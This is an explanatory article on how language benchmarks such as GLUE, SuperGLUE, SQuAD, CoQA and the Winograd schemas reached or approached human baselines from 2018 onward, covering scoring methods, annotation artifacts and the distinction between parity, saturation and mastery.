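# Benchmark saturation in language modelling since 2018: which tests reached human level, and whether forecasters saw it coming

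## What do human parity and saturation mean for a language benchmark?

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems that process text. The system might read a paragraph and answer questions about it, or decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Benchmark developers often give the same questions to a group of people, whose score under stated conditions is the human baseline. At the start of 2018, people still outscored machines on many of the tests that researchers took seriously. Over the next few years, language models passed one human baseline after another, including those on many of the harder tests that followed. What passing a baseline shows about a model depends on how its developers trained it and what the test counts as a right answer.

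### Language models and the change of method in 2018

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. The usual kind reads a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text is then the product of these estimates. For three words:

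p(t₁, t₂, t₃) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model assigns a high probability to real text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. Sebastian Ruder, in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), gave the example "The service was poor, but the food was". To predict "delicious", a model has to learn that "but" introduces a contrast. Predicting the next word therefore rewards grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world, although Ruder called it only a proxy for true understanding.

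For some years, researchers used raw text mainly to learn word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. They used these vectors to set up the first layer of a neural network, and the rest of the network learned each task from scratch. Ruder estimates in The Gradient that word vectors usually improved results by two or three percentage points. In 2015, other researchers proposed pretraining a whole language model, but it remained unclear whether one such model would help with many tasks.

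Peters, Neumann and colleagues presented ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations* (February 2018). They trained a language model on a large body of text, froze it, and fed its internal representations as extra input into existing systems for six tasks. Each system beat the previous best result on its task. On SQuAD, a Stanford reading comprehension test, their baseline system's score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

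OpenAI then dropped most of the task-specific components. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. During fine-tuning, they added a small output layer and trained the entire model further on labelled examples of one task. Three passes through the examples were usually enough. The fine-tuned models achieved the best scores to date on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems that other groups had designed for that one task.

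Google's BERT followed in October. GPT predicted each word using only the words to its left. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead selected 15% of the tokens in a text, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning it for any one task then took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's specialised hardware. BERT set new records on eleven tasks.

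GLUE, released in spring 2018 (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combines results on nine English tasks into one overall score, so successive systems can be compared on the same scale. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which describes a harder successor, lists GLUE scores of 63.7 for the strongest system with neither multitask learning nor pretraining beyond word vectors, 66.5 for one with ELMo, 72.8 for GPT and 80.2 for BERT. The human baseline was 87.1.

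The gains were uneven at first. One GLUE task, RTE, tests textual entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a news item says that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. It does not follow that Christopher Reeve had an accident, although he did, because nothing in the text implies it. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and GPT scored 56.0 on it, below the 61.7 of an older kind of system. BERT reached 70.1. GLUE's designers had included tasks with little training data to favour systems that carry over knowledge from elsewhere, so the benchmark suited the new method. But a single pretrained model also helped on all six tasks in the ELMo experiments, which came from outside GLUE.

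The year 2018 is the natural starting point because an improvement in pretraining could from then on raise scores on a dozen tests at once, whereas earlier progress on one test implied little about the next. In a 2019 lecture, *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, Sam Bowman of New York University, one of GLUE's makers, described the aim as a model that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task".

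Until about 2020, the standard method was still fine-tuning, which produced a separate model for each task. One version of BERT answered reading questions and another judged entailment, though both started from the same pretrained model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested another approach, few-shot prompting, with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with 340 million for the larger BERT. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts worked examples into the model's input, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, followed by the new question. For translation, the input would hold several English sentences with their French versions and then one English sentence alone. The parameters don't change, so the same model can do arithmetic next. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

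A score means something different for a fine-tuned model than for one given a few-shot prompt. A fine-tuned model has usually trained on thousands of examples from the same source as the test questions, and it can pick up quirks of that source. Brown and colleagues warned that a nominally human-level score of this kind "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". Few-shot prompting reduces this problem, but in 2020 it usually produced lower scores. GPT-3 scored 85.0 on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, while the best fine-tuned systems scored above 90. Few-shot prompting also doesn't prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which becomes likelier as developers train on more of the web. Brown and colleagues checked for contamination and found that it had a minimal effect on most datasets. They marked or left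 out the scores for a few datasets where it might have inflated the results.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*SQuAD* shows how these benchmarks are usually built. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. They put 80% of the articles into a training set, from which systems learn, 10% into a development set, on which developers compare versions of their system, and 10% into a test set, which gives the final score. Because they split the data by article, no test paragraph appears in the training set.

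A benchmark score is meaningful only if the answers to the test set, called labels, stay hidden. GLUE's creators kept some of its labels private and set up a website to score systems. A developer runs a system on the test questions and uploads its answers, and the site marks them and posts the result on a public leaderboard. The best score reported at a given date is called the state of the art. Keeping labels private later became rare. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, of which only four were private.

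Where each question has a fixed set of possible answers, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right. Answers in free text need something else. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the system's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the system produced):

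F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The answer scores 0 by exact match. If we leave out "the", the reference has four words, and the answer contains two of them and no others, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The phrases come from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who found that people disagreed with one another mostly over such inessential words, so their human baseline was 77.0 by exact match but 86.8 by F1. Anyone who claims that a model has passed "the human score" on SQuAD therefore needs to say which measure they mean.

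F1 is also used for yes-or-no tasks in which one answer is more common than the other. In one GLUE task, the system decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and the answer is no for 63% of the pairs. A program that always answered no would reach 63% accuracy, but its F1 would be zero because it would never find a matching pair. F1 works less well when yes is the more common answer. In GLUE's paraphrase task, which uses sentence pairs from news stories, 68% of the pairs match, so a program that always answered yes would get an F1 of about 81.

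GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores, so a task with 146 test questions counts as much as one with 391,000. Where a task has two measures, the site averages them to get that task's score.

### Parity, saturation and mastery

A model reaches human parity when its score equals or exceeds the published human baseline. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest achievable score, that it no longer distinguishes them. A model has achieved mastery when it has the skill the test is meant to measure and can apply it to material outside the test. Reports of progress often treat the three as the same, but any of them can occur without the others.

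A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions about railway notices. Every answer is a departure time, scored by exact match. Volunteers tried a sample of 100 questions and answered 92 correctly. The benchmark is meant to test whether someone can read notices well enough to catch the right train. The table gives three imagined outcomes.

| What happened | Five best model scores | Parity | Saturation | Mastery |
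|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best model found a shortcut | 95, 88, 81, 76, 70 | Yes | No | No |
| The answer key has errors | 89.6, 89.5, 89.3, 89.2, 89.0 | No | Yes | No |
| The best model used the wrong format | 71, 64, 58, 50, 41 | No | No | Yes |

The right answer in this test is nearly always whichever time is printed last in the notice. The leading model has learned to use this shortcut, so its score collapses when someone reorders the notices. An annotation artifact is a pattern like this one, which gives away the answer and was left by the people or programs that wrote the dataset.

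The faulty key gives wrong answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions, so a reader who makes no mistakes scores 90%. The volunteers scored 92% because their sample included few of those questions. The models' scores have no room left to rise. The models still cannot read notices about cancelled trains, but the test does not reveal this because it contains no such notices.

The model that answers in the wrong format reads every notice correctly, including cancellations. But it writes "the 14:05 from platform 3" where the answer key has "14:05", and exact-match scoring often counts this as an error.

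A difference between two models' scores may be due to chance. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance variation, is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For scores near 89% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about one point for each score and about 1.4 points for the difference between two. At the customary 95% level, a gap under about 2.7 points could therefore be chance. The five models with the faulty key are within 0.6 of a point of one another, whereas the shortcut model's seven-point lead is too large to attribute to chance. Comparing the models question by question would make the estimate somewhat more precise. Akhtar and colleagues base a numerical index of saturation on this kind of comparison. They leave out the human baseline because models at or above human level may still differ measurably from one another.

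On SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions with no answer in the text, human parity came before saturation. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that models passed the human score in March 2019, with an F1 of 89.47. The best score then rose to 93.01 in 2020, so the test could still measure progress after parity.

A benchmark can also saturate before any model reaches human parity. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reproduced the five best entries on SuperGLUE. On COPA, a task about choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, four of the five scored between 98.2 and 99.4, a spread of six questions in 500. The human baseline was 100, so the task had almost stopped distinguishing between the top entries before any of them reached parity.

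WiC is harder to classify from scores alone. The system must decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a phrase about nailing boards across windows. All five models scored between 77.1 and 77.7, and people scored 80.0. If many of the official answers are debatable, 80 may be close to the highest achievable score, and the task is saturated. If the answers are sound, the models are stuck well below the highest achievable score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a better method could raise the scores.

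Human parity and saturation cannot establish that a model has mastered a skill. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language benchmarks. If a benchmark has high construct validity, saturation may mean that models can do the task. But AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

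An experiment in Bowman's lecture shows how much the choice of test can matter, even for one narrow skill. He and his colleagues tested whether BERT had learned where English allows words like "any" and "ever", which need a setting such as a negation or a conditional. BERT did better than chance, but not especially well, when they used its own word predictions without further training. When they trained it to judge sentences and checked only whether it rated the correct sentence of a pair above the incorrect one, its knowledge looked "complete and perfect".

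## How fast did models pass the language-understanding and reading tests of 2018 and 2019?

GLUE appeared in April 2018, and by early July 2019 a model had passed its human baseline. Models reached human level in less than a year on SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA, two reading tests also from 2018. They took 20 months on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. These intervals depend a good deal on which human score and which measure one uses.

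### GLUE

Every GLUE task requires a judgement about one sentence or a pair of sentences. The table compares people with three systems: the best that Wang and colleagues tested at launch, BERT in October 2018, and Microsoft's MT-DNN, which led in May 2019. For tasks with two measures, the table shows their average.

| Task | What the system judges | Launch | BERT | MT-DNN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
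| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 33.6 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a line from a film review is positive | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 81.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | 73.7 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 73.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| MNLI | Entailment, in ten kinds of text | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
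| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 79.8 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
| RTE | Entailment, with little training data | 58.9 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 70.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 87.1 |

The human column comes from *Human vs. Muppet*, for which Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to answer samples of the test questions. The figures for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100, so the human score of 66.4 on CoLA doesn't mean that people got a third of the sentences wrong. MT-DNN's QNLI score is from a slightly revised version of the task, on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the original.

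Published scores for the early systems differ slightly. The SuperGLUE paper gives 66.5 for the ELMo system, the score of a version trained separately for each task. Training on all the tasks together raised the score to the 70.0 shown in the table. The same paper gives 80.2 for BERT, while Devlin and colleagues report 80.5 from the official leaderboard and an average of 82.1 that excludes WNLI.

BERT's ten-point gain had several causes, which the BERT paper's experiments help to separate. One experiment retrained the smaller of the two BERT models, which is the same size as GPT, to read only from left to right. Its accuracy on MRPC fell from 86.5 to 77.5, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 87.9 to 77.8. A system that has to mark where an answer begins does badly if it cannot see the words that follow. On MNLI it lost only 1.8 points, falling to 82.1. GPT had also scored 82.1 on MNLI after learning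 from less text, though on a different set of questions, so the extra text by itself seems to have done little for that task.

Model size also explains part of the improvement. Excluding WNLI, GPT averaged 75.1 on GLUE, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. Devlin and colleagues also varied the number of layers and found that larger models did better even on MRPC, which has only about 3,600 training examples. Earlier work had given mixed results on whether such small tasks would benefit from larger models. If they did, a laboratory could raise its scores on many tests at once by training a bigger model, without new ideas about each test.

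MT-DNN's developers added multi-task training, fine-tuning BERT on all the sentence-pair tasks jointly so that MNLI's 393,000 training examples could improve performance on RTE, a nearly identical task. MT-DNN scored 15 points higher than BERT on RTE, which added 1.7 points to its nine-task average, half of its total gain over BERT.

These gains depended on plentiful labelled data. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 5,000 examples per task, its GLUE score dropped from 80.5 to 75.8. With 500 examples it scored 68.5, below the best system when GLUE launched.

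By early July 2019 the top GLUE score was 88.4, from XLNet, a model by Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University. The SuperGLUE paper reports that a newer version of MT-DNN had also passed the human baseline. Both entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. The paper attributes the progress to larger models, more computing power, more data and better designs. But much of the final 4.5-point rise, from 83.9, came from one task, WNLI. The best score on it rose from 65.1 to 90.4 in those weeks, which added 2.8 points to the average. At that point, models outscored people on four of the nine tasks.

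GLUE had no overall human score until Nangia and Bowman provided one in May 2019, and models passed it about six weeks later. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the leaderboard, as Declerck and colleagues noted.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE included an extra test that did not count towards the overall score. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,100 entailment examples and tagged each with the kinds of knowledge it requires, such as word meaning, sentence structure, logic or facts about the world. They started from real sentences in news stories, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers, and changed as little as possible within each pair, so that word overlap would reveal little about the answer. Each pair is used in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, because someone may have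 seen hummingbirds only in flight.

Classifiers that saw only one sentence of each pair, run to check for annotation artifacts, got 32.7% and 36.4% right, about what guessing among three answers would yield. The main score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best system at launch scored 0.28.

The best score was still 0.42 in July 2019, when models had already passed people on GLUE as a whole. The questions concentrated on constructions that are rarer in MNLI. A weaker model does not explain the low score, because entrants had to use the classifier they had trained for MNLI. Models had improved on double negation but did worse than chance on some other constructions, which suggests that they were applying a rule where it does not hold. Replacing a word with a more general one normally keeps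 a sentence true: if Ann bought a spaniel, she bought a dog. Negation reverses the inference, so "Ann didn't buy a dog" implies that she didn't buy a spaniel. Wang and colleagues found that their 2018 models with an attention mechanism had learned the ordinary direction and also applied it under negation.

SuperGLUE kept the set in a simpler form with two possible answers, on which people score 0.77. The scale is slightly different, but the gap between models and people narrowed. In a 2020 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman put Google's T5 ten points behind people. In a 2023 comparison by Declerck and colleagues, the best entry was about four points behind.

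### SuperGLUE

For SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current systems could not, with public training data, a simple format and an automatic score that agrees with human judgement. They rejected many proposals because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. They tested BERT and a group of people on the rest, and dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Eight tasks remained, including two from GLUE, RTE and a reformatted version of the Winograd task.

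Using BERT to filter the tasks guaranteed an initial gap between its score and people's. The selection also favoured small training sets, and only one of the eight tasks has more than 10,000 examples. BERT averaged 69.0, or 71.5 when it was first fine-tuned on a larger related dataset for four of the tasks. That extra training raised its RTE score from 71.6 to 79.0. People averaged 89.8, which was 18.3 points above the higher BERT score.

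Most of that gap closed quickly. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists 2019 scores of 84.6 for Facebook's RoBERTa and 89.3 for T5. RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design, but its developers trained it for longer and on far more text. T5 had 11 billion parameters, over 30 times as many as the larger version of BERT. Models took until early January 2021 to close the remaining half point. VentureBeat reported that Google's T5 + Meena and Microsoft's DeBERTa did so within days of each other.

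DeBERTa scored 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as an ensemble. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as T5, so size alone does not explain the final gain. Like BERT, it was pretrained to fill in missing words, but it kept track of each word's identity and its position relative to other words separately. Position matters because words with similar neighbours can play different roles, as "store" and "mall" do in "a new store opened beside the new mall". The developers also trained the model on slightly altered examples to make it more robust. Google had not yet explained how it achieved its own result.

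Bowman told VentureBeat that he saw no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect more than a small amount of further progress. He was right, since the top score on CodeSOTA's list is 91.3, from 2022, one point above the DeBERTa ensemble.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The next table shows the human baseline for each task and the best score among the five leading entries, which Declerck and colleagues compared in 2023. It includes SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the average.

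| Task | What the system does | People | Best model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | Model |
| CB | Judges whether a text commits its writer to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 | Model |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 | People |
| MultiRC | Marks every correct answer about a paragraph | 81.8 | 89.6 | Model |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name from a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 | Model |
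| RTE | Decides whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | Model |
| WiC | Decides whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | People |
| WSC | Decides what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | People |
| Winogender | Gives the same answer when a pronoun's gender changes | 99.3 | 100.0 | Model |
| Diagnostic set | Decides entailment in difficult constructions | 76.6 | 72.9 | People |

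Models led on six of the ten tasks, but their lead on Winogender is doubtful. The Winogender column measures consistency, so a program can score 100 by giving the same answer to every question. Vega v2 scored that 100. It also had the best RTE score of the five entries, but it scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set, which is the level of guessing. Entrants must use their RTE model on the diagnostic set, so a constant or faulty submission seems more likely than a real drop in performance. The other four entries scored between 92.7 and 96.1 on Winogender, below people. Without Vega v2's Winogender score, people and models would each lead on five tasks.

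Humans lead by only three answers out of 500 on COPA and two out of 146 on the pronoun task. Their leads on word sense and the diagnostic set are larger. The model's 7.8-point lead on MultiRC is big enough to raise its average over the eight tasks by about a point, twice the margin by which the DeBERTa ensemble first beat the human baseline.

### SQuAD, CoQA and RACE

Stanford released SQuAD (now called SQuAD 1.1) in June 2016. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported an F1 of 51.0 for their system and 86.8 for people. Ten months later, in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) counted more than 17 competing teams and wrote that rivalling human performance was still an open challenge.

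Stanford University's official leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3 by exact match and 91.2 by F1, which are higher than the 2016 paper's. The first entry to beat the human exact-match score was r-net+, an ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia, which scored 82.65 on 3 January 2018. Alibaba followed two days later with 82.44. No entry beat the human F1 score for almost nine more months. Another Microsoft ensemble, nlnet, came within 0.02 points of it on 9 September and passed it on 26 September with 91.68.

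If the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard had kept the human scores from the 2016 paper, models would have passed them in July 2017 by exact match and in November 2017 by F1. Human parity on the test can therefore be dated anywhere within a 14-month span, and a headline about it means little unless the reader knows which model and human scores were compared.

All four dates fall before BERT, whose first entries are from 5 October 2018. What drove the systems that crossed the line in 2018 is hard to establish, because, as Devlin and colleagues complained, the top entries had no up-to-date public descriptions. BERT was the first single model on the list to exceed the human F1, with 91.8. An ensemble of seven reached 93.2. It also needed very little machinery specific to the task. Fine-tuning adds two lists of numbers, S and E, which help to identify the start and end of an answer. If Tᵢ stands for BERT's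 representation of word i, a candidate answer running from word i to word j gets the score

score(i, j) = S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

and the system returns the passage with the highest score. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned the best version on another question set, TriviaQA, before SQuAD, but leaving that step out cost at most 0.4 points.

SQuAD 2.0, whose first leaderboard entries are from 30 May 2018, has more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones. These questions reopened a wide gap between models and people. In September 2018, the single-model version of nlnet trailed people by 1.1 points of F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and by 12.4 points on SQuAD 2.0. The difference was a reason to doubt that near-human scores on the older test showed machines could read.

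To handle the new questions, BERT's developers gave "no answer" a score of its own, and the system answers only if its best candidate beats that score by a set margin. With this method, BERT reached an F1 of 83.1 in November 2018, when the best entry without BERT had 78.0. Almost every leading entry of the following months had BERT in its name, and some teams generated artificial questions for extra training. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed people on both measures, by 0.3 points of exact match and 0.02 of F1. The lead in F1 was too small to mean anything, but by June 2021 it had grown to 3.8 points. No single model passed people on both measures until July 2019.

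A model passed the human score on CoQA nine days after one did so on SQuAD 2.0. CoQA has 127,000 conversational questions, and many of them, such as "When was he born?", make sense only after reading earlier ones. Stanford NLP's *CoQA* leaderboard opened on 21 August 2018 with a best F1 of 65.1, against 88.8 for people. On 29 March 2019 a Microsoft ensemble scored 89.4. Microsoft's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* describes the method, which was multi-task training in stages. The model trained first on several related tasks together and then on CoQA itself. Both stages also included ordinary language modelling, which helps to prevent the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

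Unlike SQuAD, CoQA includes two sources, Reddit and science texts, that appear only in the test. The best system of August 2018 scored 6.6 points lower on these than on the five familiar sources. The drop was 1.9 points for Microsoft's system and 2.0 for people. The gain by Microsoft's system therefore extended beyond the kinds of text it had trained on, although all the questions came from the same procedure. Microsoft wrote that machine reading in general remained unsolved.

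RACE is older than the other tests except SQuAD 1.1, and its record is less clear. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) presented almost 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The best system at release got 43% right, and the paper put the ceiling for people at 95%. In 2023 the human baseline stood 21st on the leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the leading system, according to Declerck and colleagues. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so that baseline must be a second, lower human score of about 80% or less. Models had certainly passed the lower score by then, but the ranking does not show whether any had reached the 95% ceiling.

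How quickly models passed a test had much to do with when it appeared. SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA came out only a few months before BERT, which introduced the method that models used to pass them. SQuAD 1.1 had been available since 2016, and task-specific systems gradually improved on it over two years. SuperGLUE's designers had already excluded tasks that BERT could do, so models had to improve well beyond BERT to pass the human score, which took 20 months. Each date in the final table is that of the earliest known score above the human one. Wang and colleagues first posted the SuperGLUE paper in May 2019, although VentureBeat dates the benchmark to late that year.

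| Test | Release | Human score | Date passed | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 82.3 | 3 January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 91.2 | 26 September 2018 | 27 |
| RACE | April 2017 | 95 (ceiling) | Unclear; a lower human score by 2023 | Unclear |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 | About 14 |
| SQuAD 2.0, both measures | May 2018 | 86.8 exact match, 89.5 F1 | 20 March 2019 | 10 |
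| CoQA | August 2018 | 88.8 | 29 March 2019 | 7 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | Early January 2021 | 20 |

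## Which commonsense, science and reasoning tests of those years fell, and which held out?

Reading tests usually supply the facts their questions ask about, but researchers also built tests of knowledge that people rarely write down, such as the fact that a large object won't fit into a small one, and tests that require several steps of reasoning. Models came close to human scores on the Winograd schemas and SWAG by the summer of 2019. They took about three years to pass people on CommonsenseQA, almost four to match them on HellaSwag, and about five to solve most of the ARC-AGI puzzles. On WinoGrande, DROP and the multilingual XTREME, the best scores listed below are still lower than the human ones.

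### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences like this, as a better test of intelligence than Alan Turing's imitation game. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains an early example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

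The pairing was meant to defeat statistical tricks. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets one right and one wrong. The testers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program scores 50% on average. So does a program that relies on any clue other than the word that changes.

Levesque also excluded pairs that a reader could settle from what a word can describe. In one, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, and pills can't be pregnant. He excluded pairs that word association could settle too, such as one that asks whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast. The designers thought that only knowledge of the world could settle the remaining pairs.

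Few sentences satisfy all these rules. Ernest Davis of New York University, who produced most of the standard collection, wrote about three schemas an hour. Researchers usually report results on 273 of the sentences. Two studies measured human accuracy on those at 92.1% and 96.5%.

For years machines did little better than guess on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its only competition, in 2016, used 60 pronoun questions from books and other published texts, which are easier to collect than true schemas. The best of six systems got 58%. In 2018 a rule-based system that searched for evidence scored 57.1% on the 273 sentences, the first result above chance on the whole set. Language models allowed a simpler method, which was to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the version with the higher probability under the model. An ensemble of such models scored 63.7% in 2018, and OpenAI's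 GPT-2 scored 70.7% in 2019.

### The jump of 2019

GLUE contains Winograd schemas in the form of an entailment task, WNLI. The system reads the sentence about the trophy, then a second sentence such as "The trophy is too large", and decides whether the second follows from the first. A program that always gives the more common answer scores 65.1%. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman noted that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten that score. Many teams had submitted the constant answer itself. People scored 95.9% on WNLI, one of their best results on GLUE, although researchers had suggested in several papers that their systems scored poorly because the task was broken.

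That same month, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) reported 74.7% on WNLI in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They first turned each item back into a choice between nouns. A program can do this because the item's second sentence repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun, which reveals where the pronoun is. They then hid the pronoun and had BERT fill the gap, a task used throughout its pretraining.

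They then fine-tuned BERT to prefer the right noun. If c₁ is the right noun, c₂ the wrong one and s the sentence with the gap, the training reduces

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first term shrinks as BERT gives the right noun a higher probability. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun scores higher than the wrong one by a margin, β. With α at 20 and β at 0.2, ranking the wrong noun higher adds a large penalty.

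WNLI has only 634 training examples, and some of them share sentences, so the researchers generated their own automatically instead, a technique called data augmentation. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences in which the same noun occurs twice, hid the second occurrence, and offered the other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers. In the invented sentence "The museum paid the dealer after the dealer lowered the price", it would hide the second "dealer" and offer "museum" and "price" as alternatives. The program found about 130 million such sentences, and the researchers used 2.4 million. They checked 200 by hand and judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy, and the rest unsolvable or garbled. Finally, they trained BERT on about 1,300 pronoun problems that students had written for an earlier dataset.

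| Extra training for BERT | 273 schemas | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| Students' problems | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Both | 72.5 | 74.7 |

The Wikipedia sentences helped less than the method's fame suggests. Alone, they did not raise the score on the original schemas, where nearly all of the gain came from the students' problems. On WNLI, either source added about six points. The first row shows that with the items back in pronoun form, BERT beat the constant answer by one question before any extra training, so some of WNLI's apparent difficulty had come from its format.

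Training on pairs also helped. BERT trained on only half of the students' problems scored 70.3% on the 273 schemas when that half consisted of complete pairs, and 66.3% when it held one problem from each pair. A pair shows the model which word matters, because everything else stays the same.

Other groups soon applied the idea to stronger models, which explains the rise to 90.4% that Wang and colleagues reported by early July 2019. According to the 2022 history, a model scored 89.0%, two answers lower, in June. People still led by about five points. The gap started out larger on SuperGLUE's version of the task, where Wang and colleagues found that BERT trailed people by 35 points, more than on any other task.

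### WinoGrande and what the defeat meant

Scores near 90% did not show whether the models had acquired common sense or had found patterns that the schema writers had overlooked. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger set of questions in *WinoGrande* to find out. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences using a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the topics varied. Other workers checked the results, and 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

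A program called AfLite then removed questions whose answers could be guessed from statistical patterns. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discarded those questions and used RoBERTa to convert each remaining one into a list of numbers. In each round, 64 simple classifiers trained on random samples of 10,000 questions and predicted the answers to the others. The program deleted up to 500 questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers had answered correctly, and it stopped when a round found fewer than 500.

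In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey loved balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. "Exciting" refers to the balls he loved and "dull" to the blocks he ignored, so a classifier can answer correctly by matching the tone of the words, without understanding the sentence. A check for word association would have missed this pattern, because neither adjective is especially common next to "balls" or "blocks".

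After filtering with AfLite, WinoGrande had 12,282 questions. People scored 94.0% on them, BERT 64.9% and RoBERTa 79.1%. When RoBERTa saw only the words next to the gap, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, so those words were no longer enough to answer the questions. Its accuracy with the full text rose from 58.6% with 640 training examples to 79.1% with all 41,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 examples to match people.

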